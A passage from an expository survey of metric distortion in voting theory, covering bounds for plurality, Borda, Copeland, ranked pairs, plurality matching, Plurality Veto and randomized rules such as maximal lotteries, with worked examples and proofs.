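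The Borda winner has the same guarantee. A voter who prefers X to W gives X at least one more point than W, while a voter who prefers W gives W at most m − 1 more points than X. If k of the n voters prefer W, then W can match X's score only if k(m − 1) ≥ n − k, which means k ≥ n/m.

Skowron and Elkind show that both rules can reach a distortion of 2m − 1 even when everyone is on a line. The rules fail in opposite ways. In an example with ten alternatives and ten voters, nine voters are at one point and the tenth is halfway between that point and another.

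- Under plurality, the trouble comes from nine similar alternatives that stand with the nine voters. Each gets one vote. The tenth voter ranks the distant alternative W first, which puts W level with the rest.
- Under Borda, only one alternative, X, stands with the nine voters, and the other nine stand at the distant point. All ten voters rank these nine in the same order, and the tenth voter places all of them above X. X gets 81 points from its nine supporters. The highest-ranked of the distant alternatives gets 8 points from each of those supporters and 9 from the tenth voter, also 81.

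In both cases, breaking the tie the wrong way elects an alternative with a social cost of 9.5 when the best alternative has a social cost of 0.5, a ratio of 19. Plurality splits a majority's votes between similar candidates, while Borda gives an advantage to the side that runs more of them.

Veto can do even worse, because as few as one voter may prefer its winner to the best alternative. With k = 1, the lemma gives a bound of 2n − 1, which grows with the number of voters. Suppose 99 voters stand at X and rank X, W, Z, and one voter ranks W, Z, X. Veto elects W because it is the only alternative that nobody ranks last. If W and Z share a point and the last voter stands halfway between that point and X, then the voters' total distance to W is 199 times their total distance to X. The same bound applies to *k-approval*, in which each voter gives one point to each of her top k alternatives, for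 any k between 2 and m − 1.

### How Copeland reaches 5

A Copeland winner can lose its contest with the best alternative, possibly by a wide margin, so the lemma alone gives it no constant bound. It does have an indirect route. Suppose the Copeland winner W loses to X. Then there must be some Y such that W beats Y and Y beats X. Otherwise X would beat everything that W beats, and also W itself, so X would have more wins. (If a contest is tied, a fixed rule decides which side counts as the winner.)

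Applying the lemma to each step gives a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, but the two worst cases cannot happen together. W's total distance from the voters can be three times Y's only if half the voters stand at Y. But Y's total distance can be three times X's only if half the voters stand at X and the rest midway between X and Y, which leaves nobody at Y.

A finer argument uses both majorities at once. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) gives the steps in a more general form. Let D be the distance from W to X, and e the distance from Y to X. The aim is to show that voters are on average at least D/4 from X.

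1. A voter who prefers Y to X is at least e/2 from X, for the same reason as in the lemma.
2. A voter who prefers W to Y is at least (D − e)/2 from X. Her distance to X plus e is at least her distance to Y. That is at least her distance to W, which is at least D minus her distance to X.
3. A voter who prefers W to Y and Y to X also prefers W to X, so she is at least D/2 from X. This is exactly the sum of the two amounts above.
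4. Suppose e is less than D. At least half the voters support each step, so the average distance from X is at least half of e/2 plus half of (D − e)/2, which is D/4. If e is D or more, the voters who prefer Y to X are enough by themselves, since half of e/2 is already at least D/4.
5. The total cost of X is therefore at least nD/4. No voter pays more than D extra for W, so W costs at most nD more than X, and nD is at most four times the cost of X. The cost of W is thus at most five times the cost of X.

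The proof requires only that the winner can reach every rival in at most two majority steps. The alternatives with this property form the *uncovered set*, and any rule that picks from it has distortion at most 5.

Copeland cannot guarantee a distortion below 5, as the following example shows. W, X and Y lie on a line in that order, with X two units from each of the others. Fifty voters are at X and rank X, W, Y. Another fifty are halfway between X and Y and rank Y, X, W. One more voter is two units from all three alternatives and ranks W, Y, X. Then W beats Y by 51 to 50, Y beats X by 51 to 50, and X beats W by 100 to 1. Each alternative has one win, so a tie-break may elect W, whose total distance from the voters is 252, compared with 52 for X. The ratio is about 4.8 and approaches 5 as the two large groups grow.

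In this example, Copeland treats a win by 100 to 1 and a win by 51 to 50 alike. Any deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each contest, as Copeland does, cannot distinguish between three alternatives that beat one another in a cycle, so its distortion is at least 5 (*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*).

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl also compare alternatives by the cost to the median voter instead of the total cost. Copeland's distortion under this measure is again 5, and no deterministic rule can do better. Plurality, Borda and veto have unbounded distortion under it once there are three alternatives.

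### The ranked-pairs conjecture

One way to improve on Copeland is to take the size of each majority into account. *Ranked pairs* sorts the pairwise results from largest majority to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It elects the alternative that loses none of the accepted contests. In the example above, ranked pairs first accepts X's 100-to-1 win, so it never elects W.

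Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved that the distortion of ranked pairs is at most 3 when the majority results contain no cycle of more than four alternatives. They conjectured that this bound holds for every profile, which would have made ranked pairs an optimal deterministic rule.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala refuted the conjecture. The smallest counterexample in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* has five alternatives, which is the first size that the earlier proof does not cover. With 31 voters, it looks like this:

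| Voters | Ranking | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | d, e, b, c, a | 1 for d and e; 3 for b and c; 5 for a |
| 10 | e, c, d, a, b | 0 for e; 2 for c and d; 4 for a and b |
| 11 | a, b, c, d, e | 2 for every alternative |

Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats e, each by 21 votes to 10. Ranked pairs accepts these four results first. In every other pair, the later letter wins by 20 votes to 11, so e beats a, for example. Accepting any of these results would complete a cycle, so ranked pairs discards them all and elects a. The voters' total distance to a is 50 + 40 + 22 = 112, while their total distance to e is 10 + 0 + 22 = 32, a ratio of 3.5. Larger versions raise the ratio to 5. The *Schulze method*, another rule that uses the sizes of majorities, also elects a and has the same problem.

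Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, proved that 5 was far too low, because the distortion of both rules grows in proportion to √m. His upper bound generalises the argument for Copeland to longer chains. If at least half the voters prefer each alternative in a chain of ℓ alternatives to the next, the first alternative's total distance from the voters is at most 2ℓ − 1 times the last's. Each extra step therefore adds 2 to the factor, whereas repeated use of the lemma would multiply it by 3.

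Suppose the ranked-pairs winner W loses to the best alternative X. Ranked pairs must have discarded that result because it had already accepted a chain of results leading from W to X, each with a majority at least as large. There are two possibilities:

- If at least one voter in √(2m) prefers W to X, the lemma for a single comparison gives a bound of order √m.
- Otherwise nearly everyone prefers X to W, and every link in the chain is at least as close to unanimous. One can then skip about √(m/2) links at a time and still have half the voters on one's side. The chain has at most m alternatives, so about √(2m) such steps are enough, and the chain bound is again of order √m.

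Kempe also extended the counterexample to show that the distortion of ranked pairs does grow with the number of alternatives. When there are many alternatives, ranked pairs therefore has a worse worst-case distortion than Copeland, even though it uses more information. Later rules did achieve a distortion of 3, but by a different method.

### Bounds for common rules

| Rule | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
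| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 |
| Veto | up to 2n − 1, so no bound in terms of m |
| Single transferable vote | between order √(log m) and order log m |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | order √m |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Any deterministic rule | at least 3 |

Plurality, Borda and veto are all *scoring rules*, which award points by position. Skowron and Elkind proved that every scoring rule has a distortion of at least 1 + 2√(ln m − 1), so no choice of points gives a constant bound. This result matters more in theory than for most ballots, because the lower bound is only about 4.8 for 100 alternatives and passes Copeland's 5 only when there are more than 148. Electing the alternative with the highest harmonic score does modestly better than plurality and Borda, with a distortion of at most order m/√(ln m).

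Under the *single transferable vote* (STV), the alternative with the fewest first places drops out in each round, and its supporters' ballots pass to their next remaining choice. This fixes plurality's problem with similar candidates. In the example with nine similar candidates, their votes accumulate as they drop out, and W would lose a final round nine votes to one.

STV can still elect an alternative far from most voters through a series of small steps. Skowron and Elkind's bad case is a tree with most of the voters near its leaves. STV eliminates the alternatives at the leaves first, then those one level up, and each time the ballots pass to an alternative slightly farther away. The alternative at the root eventually wins, although another alternative, one step from all the leaves, has a much smaller total distance to the voters.

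The orders of growth in the table are of little use for judging STV on a ballot of ordinary length. Skowron and Elkind's lower bound, (√(log₂ m) − 2)/4, doesn't exceed 3 until m passes 2¹⁹⁶. Their upper bound has large constants, so for ten alternatives it guarantees only that STV's ratio is at most about 51, whereas plurality's is at most 19.

*Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021) proves that STV's distortion is at most 15 for any number of alternatives if everyone's position lies on a line, such as a left–right political spectrum. Plurality's distortion can still reach 2m − 1 on a line with m alternatives, so STV has the better guarantee when there are nine or more.

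## How was the best deterministic ratio of 3 reached?

After ranked pairs failed, Copeland's guarantee of 5 remained the best known for a deterministic rule, well above the lower bound of 3. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that no rule could get below 5 using only the pairwise counts, which are the numbers of voters who prefer each alternative to each of the others. Munagala and Wang disproved this in 2019 with a rule whose distortion is 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

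### The 4.236 rule

Copeland's ratio of 5 arises when the winner W loses to the best alternative X but beats a third alternative Y that beats X. When W beats X directly, the ratio is at most 3. Munagala and Wang balance the two cases by allowing W to lose to X by a moderate margin in the direct case and requiring a larger majority for Y over X in the indirect case.

Fix a share λ of at least 1/2. An alternative W belongs to the *λ-weighted uncovered set* if it passes one of two tests against every rival X:

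- At least a share 1 − λ of the voters prefer W to X.
- There is a third alternative Y such that at least 1 − λ of the voters prefer W to Y and at least λ prefer Y to X.

With λ = 1/2, this is essentially the ordinary uncovered set. With λ = 0.6, W can lose to X by 60 votes to 40 and still pass.

Some alternative always passes against every rival. If none did, one could start at any alternative and keep moving to a rival that the current one fails against. This would eventually produce a cycle X₁, X₂, …, X_k in which each alternative fails against the next and X_k fails against X₁. The share of voters who prefer X₁ to X₂ is below 1 − λ, because X₁ fails against X₂. The share who prefer X₁ to X_k is above λ, because X_k fails against X₁. Between X₂ and X_k, the share who prefer X₁ must therefore rise from λ or less at some alternative P to more than λ at the next alternative, Q. This means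 that at least 1 − λ of the voters prefer P to X₁, and more than λ prefer X₁ to Q. P therefore passes against Q through X₁, which contradicts the assumption that each alternative in the cycle fails against the next.

For each λ, the rule's distortion is the larger of the two figures in its row. If W passes the first test, the lemma for a single comparison bounds the ratio by 2/(1 − λ) − 1. If W passes only the second, the worst case is the larger of that bound and 1 + 2/λ.

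| λ | 2/(1 − λ) − 1 | 1 + 2/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.55 | 3.44 | 4.64 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| 0.618 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 0.65 | 4.71 | 4.08 |

The two figures are equal when λ² + λ = 1, which makes λ = (√5 − 1)/2, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Both figures then equal 2 + √5.

No other λ gives a better rule. In an example for the indirect route, W, X and Y lie on a line in that order, with X two units from each of the others. Of 100 voters, 38 stand at X and rank X, W, Y, while 62 stand halfway between X and Y and rank Y, X, W. The voters' total distance is 38 × 2 + 62 × 3 = 262 to W and 62 to X, a ratio of about 4.23. Munagala and Wang left open whether a different kind of rule based on pairwise counts could do better.

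Their rule also has no better guarantee than Copeland for the voters farthest from the winner. In one of their examples, one alternative is one unit from every voter, but the rule may elect another that is five units from some of them.

### A condition that would give 3

The indirect route uses the same intermediate alternative Y for all voters. Munagala and Wang's second idea was to let it vary. To compare W with X, they try to assign each voter i a partner j so that every voter is a partner exactly once (a voter may be their own partner). Each pair needs an alternative c, possibly W or X itself, such that i likes W at least as much as c, and j likes c at least as much as X.

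In graph theory, such an assignment is called a *perfect matching*. If the voters are listed in two columns, with a line from i on the left to j on the right whenever a suitable c exists, a perfect matching is a set of n lines that touches every voter in each column exactly once. An alternative W that has a perfect matching against every rival belongs to the *matching uncovered set*, and Munagala and Wang proved that any such W has distortion at most 3.

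Kempe arrived at the same condition independently, through a general method for proving distortion bounds. Given a profile, a winner W and a rival X, a linear program can find the worst metric for W. It maximises the voters' total distance to W, subject to the rankings and the triangle inequality, with their total distance to X fixed at 1. A rule that solves this program for every pair, and elects the alternative whose worst ratio against any rival is smallest, has the lowest possible distortion on every profile. But solving the program for individual profiles does not show how high that distortion can go across all profiles.

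Kempe therefore turned to the program's *dual*, a second linear program in which every feasible solution gives an upper bound on the first. The dual contains no distances. He showed that one can treat it as a problem of routing flow through a grid with a cell for each combination of a voter and an alternative. One unit starts in each voter's cell for W, and all of it must end in cells for X. There are two kinds of move, and each stands for an inequality:

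- Flow may move from voter i's cell for x to her cell for y if she prefers x to y, because d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y).
- Flow may move sideways from i's cell for x to j's cell for x, because d(i, x) ≤ d(j, x) + d(i, X) + d(j, X). This adds one charge to i and one to j.

A voter also incurs one charge for each unit that ends in her cell for X. Adding up the inequalities shows that the cost of W is at most the sum, over all voters, of each voter's total charge times her distance to X. That sum is at most the largest total charge times the cost of X. To prove a distortion of at most 5, for example, it is enough to find a routing in which no voter's total charge exceeds 5.

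Kempe used this method to derive both earlier bounds from one formula. If a share p of the voters prefer W to Y and a share q prefer Y to X, the cost of W is at most max(2/p − 1, 1 + 2/q) times the cost of X. Two bare majorities (p = q = 1/2) give the bound of 5 for Copeland's rule, and p = 0.382 and q = 0.618 give the bound of 4.236.

The method also replaces Munagala and Wang's long case analysis for the matching condition with a shorter proof. Suppose voter i has partner j and intermediate alternative c.

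1. Since i likes W at least as much as c, d(i, W) ≤ d(i, c).
2. By the sideways inequality, d(i, c) ≤ d(j, c) + d(i, X) + d(j, X).
3. Since j likes c at least as much as X, d(j, c) ≤ d(j, X).

Together these give d(i, W) ≤ d(i, X) + 2d(j, X). Each voter appears once as i and once as j, so summing over all pairs shows that the voters' total distance to W is at most three times their total distance to X.

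Nobody could prove that every profile has such an alternative. Munagala and Wang proved it for up to three alternatives or up to three voters. They then checked every profile of certain small sizes by computer, such as four alternatives with up to 20 voters and seven alternatives with up to seven voters. Kempe verified his own versions of the conjecture for up to seven alternatives. These searches found no counterexample, but small cases had been misleading before. Ranked pairs achieves 3 whenever there are at most four alternatives, but not in general.

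### Plurality matching

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) settled the question by proving a stronger claim, in which the intermediate alternative is always the partner's favourite. The *domination graph* of an alternative a joins voter i on the left to voter j on the right if i likes a at least as much as j's favourite. The paper's rule, *plurality matching*, elects an alternative whose domination graph has a perfect matching.

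A matching that meets this condition works against every rival, because j likes her favourite at least as much as any other alternative. Munagala and Wang's condition is less strict, since it allows a different matching for each rival. The stricter condition also leads to a direct proof of the bound. Let a be the winner and b any other alternative.

1. Each voter is at least as close to a as to her partner's favourite. The cost of a is therefore at most the sum of the distances from each voter to her partner's favourite.
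2. By the triangle inequality, each of these distances is at most the voter's distance to b plus the distance from b to her partner's favourite. The first parts add up to the cost of b.
3. Everyone is a partner exactly once, so the second parts add up to the distances from b to every voter's own favourite.
4. By the triangle inequality again, the distance from b to j's favourite is at most j's distance to b plus her distance to her favourite. The latter is no greater than her distance to b, so the whole is at most 2d(j, b).
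5. The cost of a is therefore at most the cost of b plus twice the cost of b.

The bound in the fourth step is looser than necessary for voters who are close to their favourites. If each voter's distance to her favourite is at most α times her distance to any other alternative, the same proof gives a distortion of at most 2 + α. When the members of a group choose one of themselves and each ranks herself first, α is 0 and the guarantee is 2. No deterministic rule can do much better in that setting. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove a lower bound of 2 − 2/m for an even number m of alternatives, which is 1.8 for ten alternatives.

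### Why existence was the hard part

The proof of 3 takes five lines once the matching exists. The difficulty was to show that at least one alternative has one.

By Hall's theorem, a standard result, an alternative a has a perfect matching exactly when no group of voters *blocks* it. A group S blocks the alternative a if its members have too few possible partners. This happens when the alternatives that at least one member likes no more than a, including a itself, have fewer first places in total than S has members. This is easy to test for a single alternative. To prove that some alternative always has a perfect matching, one has to show that groups can never block every alternative at once, even though different groups may block different alternatives and may overlap in any way.

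Gkatzelis and colleagues did this with their *ranking-matching lemma*. The lemma covers any non-negative weights on voters and alternatives, as long as each group's weights add up to 1. Plurality matching is the case in which all voters have equal weight and each alternative's weight is its share of first-place votes. They prove the lemma by contradiction, starting from a counterexample with the fewest voters.

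1. Every alternative in this election has a blocking group. For each one, choose a group that no longer blocks if anyone leaves it.
2. Let a be an alternative whose blocking group S has the greatest weight, with a further rule to settle ties. Let D be the set of alternatives that some member of S likes no more than a. Since S blocks a, S outweighs D, so the alternatives outside D outweigh the voters outside S.
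3. Remove S and D. What remains has fewer voters, so the lemma holds for it once the weights have been rescaled to add up to 1. Some remaining alternative b therefore has no blocking group in the smaller election.
4. In the full election, b has a blocking group T. The choice of a ensures that T leaves out at least one member of S. The members of T who belong to S therefore do not block a, and they cannot block b either, because everyone in S prefers b to a.
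5. The other members of T do not block b, by step 3. The first part of T has enough weight among the alternatives in D, and the second has enough among those outside D. The two amounts add up, so T does not block b, which is a contradiction.

The lemma has to cover arbitrary weights because of the rescaling in step 3. Even if the original weights are first-place counts, the weights in the smaller election generally are not.

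This argument's only procedure for finding the winner is to test the alternatives one at a time. A computer can do this quickly, but the rule would be hard to explain to voters.

### Plurality Veto

Two years later, Kizilkaya and Kempe, in *PLURALITYVETO* (2022), replaced both the search and the existence proof with a rule that one can run by hand:

1. Each alternative starts with a score equal to its number of first places. Those with a score of 0 are out.
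2. The voters take turns in some order. Each takes one point from the alternative she likes least among those still standing.
3. An alternative drops out when its score reaches 0. The last one standing wins.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, voter 3 ranks b, c, a, and voters 4 and 5 rank c, b, a. The scores start at 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c.

| Voter | Takes a point from | Scores afterwards (a, b, c) | Who gave that point |
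|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 2, 1, 1 | voter 4 |
| 2 | c | 2, 1, 0 | voter 5 |
| 3 | a | 1, 1, 0 | voter 1 |
| 4 | a | 0, 1, 0 | voter 2 |
| 5 | b | 0, 0, 0 | voter 3 |

Alternative c drops out after the second turn and a after the fourth, so b wins, although it has only one first place.

The last column is a perfect matching for b. There are n points at the start and n turns, so each veto cancels one voter's first-place vote, and that voter becomes the partner of the voter casting the veto. When voter 1 took a point from c, b had not been eliminated, so she must like b at least as much as c, which is voter 4's favourite. The same holds on every turn because the winner is never eliminated. Each voter therefore likes the winner at least as much as her partner's favourite, as the domination graph requires. The distortion is at most 3, and since the procedure always ends with a winner, it also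 proves that an alternative with such a matching exists.

Kizilkaya and Kempe extend this to the full ranking-matching lemma with *Fractional Veto*. Voters and alternatives can start with any weights, as long as the two groups have equal totals. A voter removes weight from her least-liked remaining alternative until she or the alternative has no weight left, and the process ends after at most n + m steps. The resulting proof takes only a few lines and replaces the argument from a smallest counterexample.

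Plurality Veto only requires each voter to name her favourite alternative and, later, her least favourite of those remaining. Unless she has submitted a full ranking, she may have to wait for n − 1 other voters before giving the second answer. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) uses the rule as a component of a procedure with fewer rounds.

Plurality Veto's metric guarantee does not carry over to unit-sum utilities. In the five-voter election, the unit-sum distortion is 7 for b, 4.75 for a and 4 for c, so b is the worst choice. Plurality Veto can elect an alternative that only one voter ranks first, so its unit-sum distortion can grow with the number of voters. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* modifies the rule so that its metric distortion is still constant, though no longer 3, and its unit-sum distortion is of order m².

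### The veto core and a rule without a veto order

The order of the vetoes can decide the election. If the same five people vote in the order 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, voters 3 and 4 eliminate a. Voter 5 then removes b's only point, and c wins. Both winners have a distortion of at most 3, but b beats each rival three votes to two. Nothing in the ballots justifies putting voter 3 before voter 1. With two voters and two alternatives, whoever vetoes first gets her favourite. The rule therefore violates *anonymity*, the requirement that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result.

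In *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) set out to remove this arbitrariness. They first interpreted Hall's condition in terms of coalitions. Suppose each voter can cancel one first-place vote. To remove c, a coalition may first have to cancel the votes of alternatives that some of its members like even less. It can be sure of removing c if it has more members than there are first-place votes for c and all those alternatives combined. The *plurality veto core* consists of the alternatives that no coalition can remove in this way, and these are exactly the possible winners under plurality matching.

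In the five-voter election, voters 3, 4 and 5 all rank a last. They outnumber the two voters who rank a first, so they can remove it. No coalition can remove b or c, so both are in the core.

The idea comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, whose 1981 veto core gave all alternatives equal weight. A group with a given share of the voters can then block roughly that share of the alternatives. In the example, each alternative would have a weight of 5/3 votes, so voters 1 and 2, who rank c last, could together remove it. Only b would remain. Equal weights thus protect minorities more, while first-place weights better protect alternatives with many supporters. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggest that weights in between could produce a range of compromises.

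The same connection turns some older methods into rules with a distortion of 3. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (Peters, 2023) shows how to do this with STV, whose distortion has no constant bound when it is used to elect a single winner. The modified rule replaces each alternative with as many copies as it has first places, reverses every ballot, and uses the committee version of STV to fill n − 1 seats. The alternative whose copy is left without a seat wins. Every method that Peters knew to reach 3 depended on this copying step or an equivalent use of first-place counts.

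To avoid choosing a veto order, Kizilkaya and Kempe have all voters veto at once. Each alternative's score again starts at its number of first-place votes, but a score of 0 does not by itself eliminate an alternative. From time 0 to time 1, each voter lowers the score of her least-liked remaining alternative at one point per unit of time. An alternative is eliminated only if a voter tries to lower its score when it is already 0, and she then moves on to her next-lowest choice. Every alternative that survives to time 1 wins, so ties are possible.

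In the five-voter election, this works as follows:

- Voters 3, 4 and 5 oppose a, whose two points last until time 2/3. Voters 1 and 2 meanwhile reduce c to 2/3 of a point.
- Voter 3 now joins them against c, which runs out at time 8/9. Voters 4 and 5 oppose b, which falls to 5/9.
- All five voters oppose b for the remaining 1/9 of the time, so its score reaches 0 exactly at time 1.

The rule elects b alone, and no order of voting could have changed that.

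Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that the rule is anonymous and treats all alternatives alike, and that adding one voter who ranks a tied winner first breaks the tie in its favour. The rule also satisfies weak monotonicity, elects any alternative that a majority ranks first, and never elects one that a majority ranks last. If every member of the plurality veto core were declared a winner, one extra voter might not break a tie. For example, if one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, all three alternatives are in the core. Adding a third voter who ranks b, a, c leaves both a and b in the core, but under simultaneous vetoes b wins outright.

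The rule is not Condorcet consistent, as a small example shows. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, d, two rank c, b, d, a, two rank d, b, a, c, and one ranks a, c, d, b. Alternative b beats each rival by four votes to three. But nobody ranks b first, so the one voter who ranks it last eliminates it immediately, and a eventually wins. Plurality matching and Plurality Veto also exclude b, even though its distortion is at most 2 × 7/4 − 1 = 2.5 by the lemma for a single comparison. So a rule with the best possible worst case over all profiles can still, on a particular profile, reject an alternative whose distortion is guaranteed to be below 3.

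### When the output is a ranking

A hiring committee may need to rank its candidates so it knows whom to approach if the first choice declines. In *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) ask whether a rule that must return a whole ranking can still achieve a distortion of 3.

In their model, each voter gives every position in the ranking a weight, and no position weighs more than the one above it. Her cost for the ranking is the sum of her distances to the alternatives, each multiplied by the weight of that alternative's position. The model reduces to an ordinary election when only first place has weight, and to the election of a committee of k when the first k places have equal weight and the rest have none.

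A natural way to build a ranking is to elect a winner, remove it, and repeat with the remaining candidates. When the rule is given everyone's weights, repeating a single-winner rule with distortion β produces a ranking with distortion at most 3β. Kizilkaya and colleagues also construct cases in which every choice is within a factor β of the best available one, but the whole ranking is worse than the best ranking by a factor of 2β. A guarantee for each separate choice is therefore not enough to prove an overall distortion of 3.

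Repeating Fractional Veto to fill each position in a ranking achieves a distortion of 3, though the proof relies on how the rule works as well as on its single-winner bound. No deterministic rule can do better, because a ranking in which only first place counts is an ordinary election, where 3 is already the best possible. A weighted version of Copeland has a proven upper bound of 7, and whether its true distortion is 5 is left open.

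The rule may not know the weights but may know that all voters share the same ones. Repeating a single-winner rule then gives a distortion of at most

> 1 + (β − 1) × (first weight − last weight) ÷ first weight

If all positions have equal weight, every ranking has the same total cost, so the distortion is 1. If last place has half the weight of first place and β is 3, the bound is 2.

When the weights are unknown and differ between voters, no guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Suppose one voter stands at a and another at b, one unit away, and the rule returns the ranking a, b. If both voters care only about first place, with a weight of 1 for the first voter and 1,000 for the second, the total weighted distance is 1,000 for this ranking and 1 for the reverse.

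Requiring each voter's weights to add up to 1 limits the distortion, but the best possible distortion still grows in proportion to m, the number of alternatives. It lies between m/2 and 8m + 3, or between 5 and 83 for ten alternatives. A voter who cares only about first place gives it a weight of 1, while one who cares equally about all positions gives it 1/m, so voters' first-place weights can differ by a factor of m. Setting every voter's first-place weight to 1 instead also leads to a distortion of order m. The triangle inequality limits how much voters' distances can differ, but not how much voters care about each position.

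## Can a randomized rule do better than 3?

When voters split evenly between two alternatives, a deterministic rule has to elect one of them, and that one may have three times the cost of the other. A coin toss picks the lower-cost alternative half the time, so its expected cost is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 times the lower cost. Nobody knew for years whether some lottery could do this well in every election, until two teams showed in 2021 that none can. The first randomized rule guaranteed to stay below 3 by a fixed margin came in 2023. Since September 2026, the best known guarantee has been 2.1248, just above the lower bound of 2.1126.

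### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, which elects a random voter's favourite, has a metric distortion of 3 − 2/n for n voters. Anshelevich and colleagues credit this result to Anshelevich and Postl. To see why the result holds, let X be the best alternative, and suppose the rule draws voter j, whose favourite is F.

1. Voter j pays no more for F than for X.
2. By the triangle inequality, any other voter i pays at most d(i, X) + d(j, X) + d(j, F) for F, which is at most d(i, X) + 2d(j, X).
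3. Summing over all voters, F costs at most 2(n − 1) × d(j, X) more than X.
4. The rule draws each voter with probability 1/n, so on average d(j, X) is 1/n of the cost of X. The expected cost is therefore at most 1 + 2(n − 1)/n = 3 − 2/n times the cost of X.

The worst case can be a nearly unanimous election. Suppose X and W are one unit apart, 99 voters stand at X, and one voter stands halfway between X and W and votes for W. The voters' total distance is 0.5 from X and 99.5 from W. The expected total distance is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 99.5 = 1.49, which is 2.98 times the total for X. About two-thirds of that expected distance comes from a 1% chance of electing W, whose total is 199 times that of X. An average over such draws may not be very reassuring to a group that votes only once.

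Random dictatorship works even when alternatives arrive one at a time and the group can't return to one it has rejected, as when a committee interviews job applicants. The group can draw a voter at random at the start and always keep her favourite so far. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, show that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13 (about 3.61) in this setting.

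Other rules improve the bound to 3 − 2/m, which helps when there are few alternatives. Kempe found one, and Gkatzelis and colleagues found another, *Smart Dictatorship*, which uses only how many voters rank each alternative first. They also proved that no rule that uses only these counts can do better. When the members of a group elect one of themselves and each ranks herself first, drawing a member at random has distortion at most 2 − 2/m, or 1.8 for ten members. No randomized rule can guarantee less than 1.4 in that case.

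With two alternatives, 3 − 2/m equals 2, which is the best possible. If a share s of the voters prefer a to b, then by the lemma for a single comparison, the best lottery elects a and b with probabilities proportional to s² and (1 − s)². If two-thirds of the voters prefer a, this lottery elects a with probability 4/5 and has a distortion of 1.8, while electing a with certainty has a distortion of 2.

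### Why 2 looked attainable

No randomized rule can guarantee a distortion below 2. In the even split, any lottery gives at least one alternative a probability of 1/2 or more, and that alternative may be the one whose total distance from the voters is three times the other's. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some randomized rule guarantees 2, as Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*.

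There were good reasons to believe this. The same two-alternative election gives the deterministic lower bound of 3, which turned out to be attainable. In 2016, Feldman and colleagues used their *Spike mechanism* to prove that a lottery can achieve 2 for any number of alternatives when everyone's position lies on a line. The lower bound of 2 holds on a line too.

An election with 20 voters and only three alternatives refutes the conjecture. The table gives each voter's distances to a, b and c in two metrics consistent with the ballots.

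| Voters | Ranking | Costs if a is best | Costs if b is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1 | a, c, b | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 9 | b, a, c | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 9 | c, a, b | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total | | 9, 20, 20 | 14.5, 5.5, 15.5 |

Suppose a lottery picks a with probability p. If a is best, the ratio is (20 − 11p)/9. The ballots are symmetric between b and c, so we can assume b gets at most half of the remaining probability. If b is best, the ratio is then at least (21 + 8p)/11. As p increases, the first expression falls and the second rises. They are equal when p is about 0.16, where both are about 2.026, so no lottery has a distortion below 2.025 on this profile.

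Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan disproved the conjecture in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021). They proved lower bounds of 2.0261 for three alternatives and 2.0496 for four, rising to about 2.1126 as the number of alternatives grows. They also showed that 2.0261 is the best possible distortion for three alternatives and conjectured that their bounds are exact for any number of alternatives. Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy independently disproved the conjecture in the same month with a lower bound of 2.0631. Their example has seven alternatives, according to Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026).

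### Maximal lotteries

Getting below 3 was difficult because several large classes of rules cannot do it. One is the class of rules that elect only candidates who are some voter's favourite. Suppose each of n voters has a different favourite, and all rank the same candidate, a, second. Each voter is one unit from her favourite and from a, and three units from everyone else's favourite. The total distance from the voters is then n for a and 1 + 3(n − 1) = 3n − 2 for each favourite. Any lottery over the favourites therefore has a ratio of 3 − 2/n, which approaches 3 as n grows. Rules that use only pairwise counts cannot beat 3 either, and Munagala and Wang note that the same is true of strategyproof rules.

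*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) nonetheless starts from a rule based on pairwise counts. Germain Kreweras proposed this rule, called *maximal lotteries*, in 1965. It uses a game in which two players each name an alternative. The first player's payoff is the majority margin, the number of voters who prefer that player's alternative minus the number who prefer the second player's. The rule returns an equilibrium lottery of this game, which on average does at least as well as any opponent. Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, is based on the same game.

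If a strict Condorcet winner exists, both players should name it, so the lottery elects it with certainty. In a cycle, any alternative named with certainty would lose to another, so the players have to randomize. Suppose 40 voters rank x, y, z; 35 rank y, z, x; and 25 rank z, x, y. Then x beats y by 30 votes, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 20.

The equilibrium gives each alternative a probability proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. That is 50 for x, 20 for y and 30 for z, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To check this, work out the lottery's average margin against each possible opponent:

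- Against x: 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.
- Against y: 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0.
- Against z: 0.2 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.

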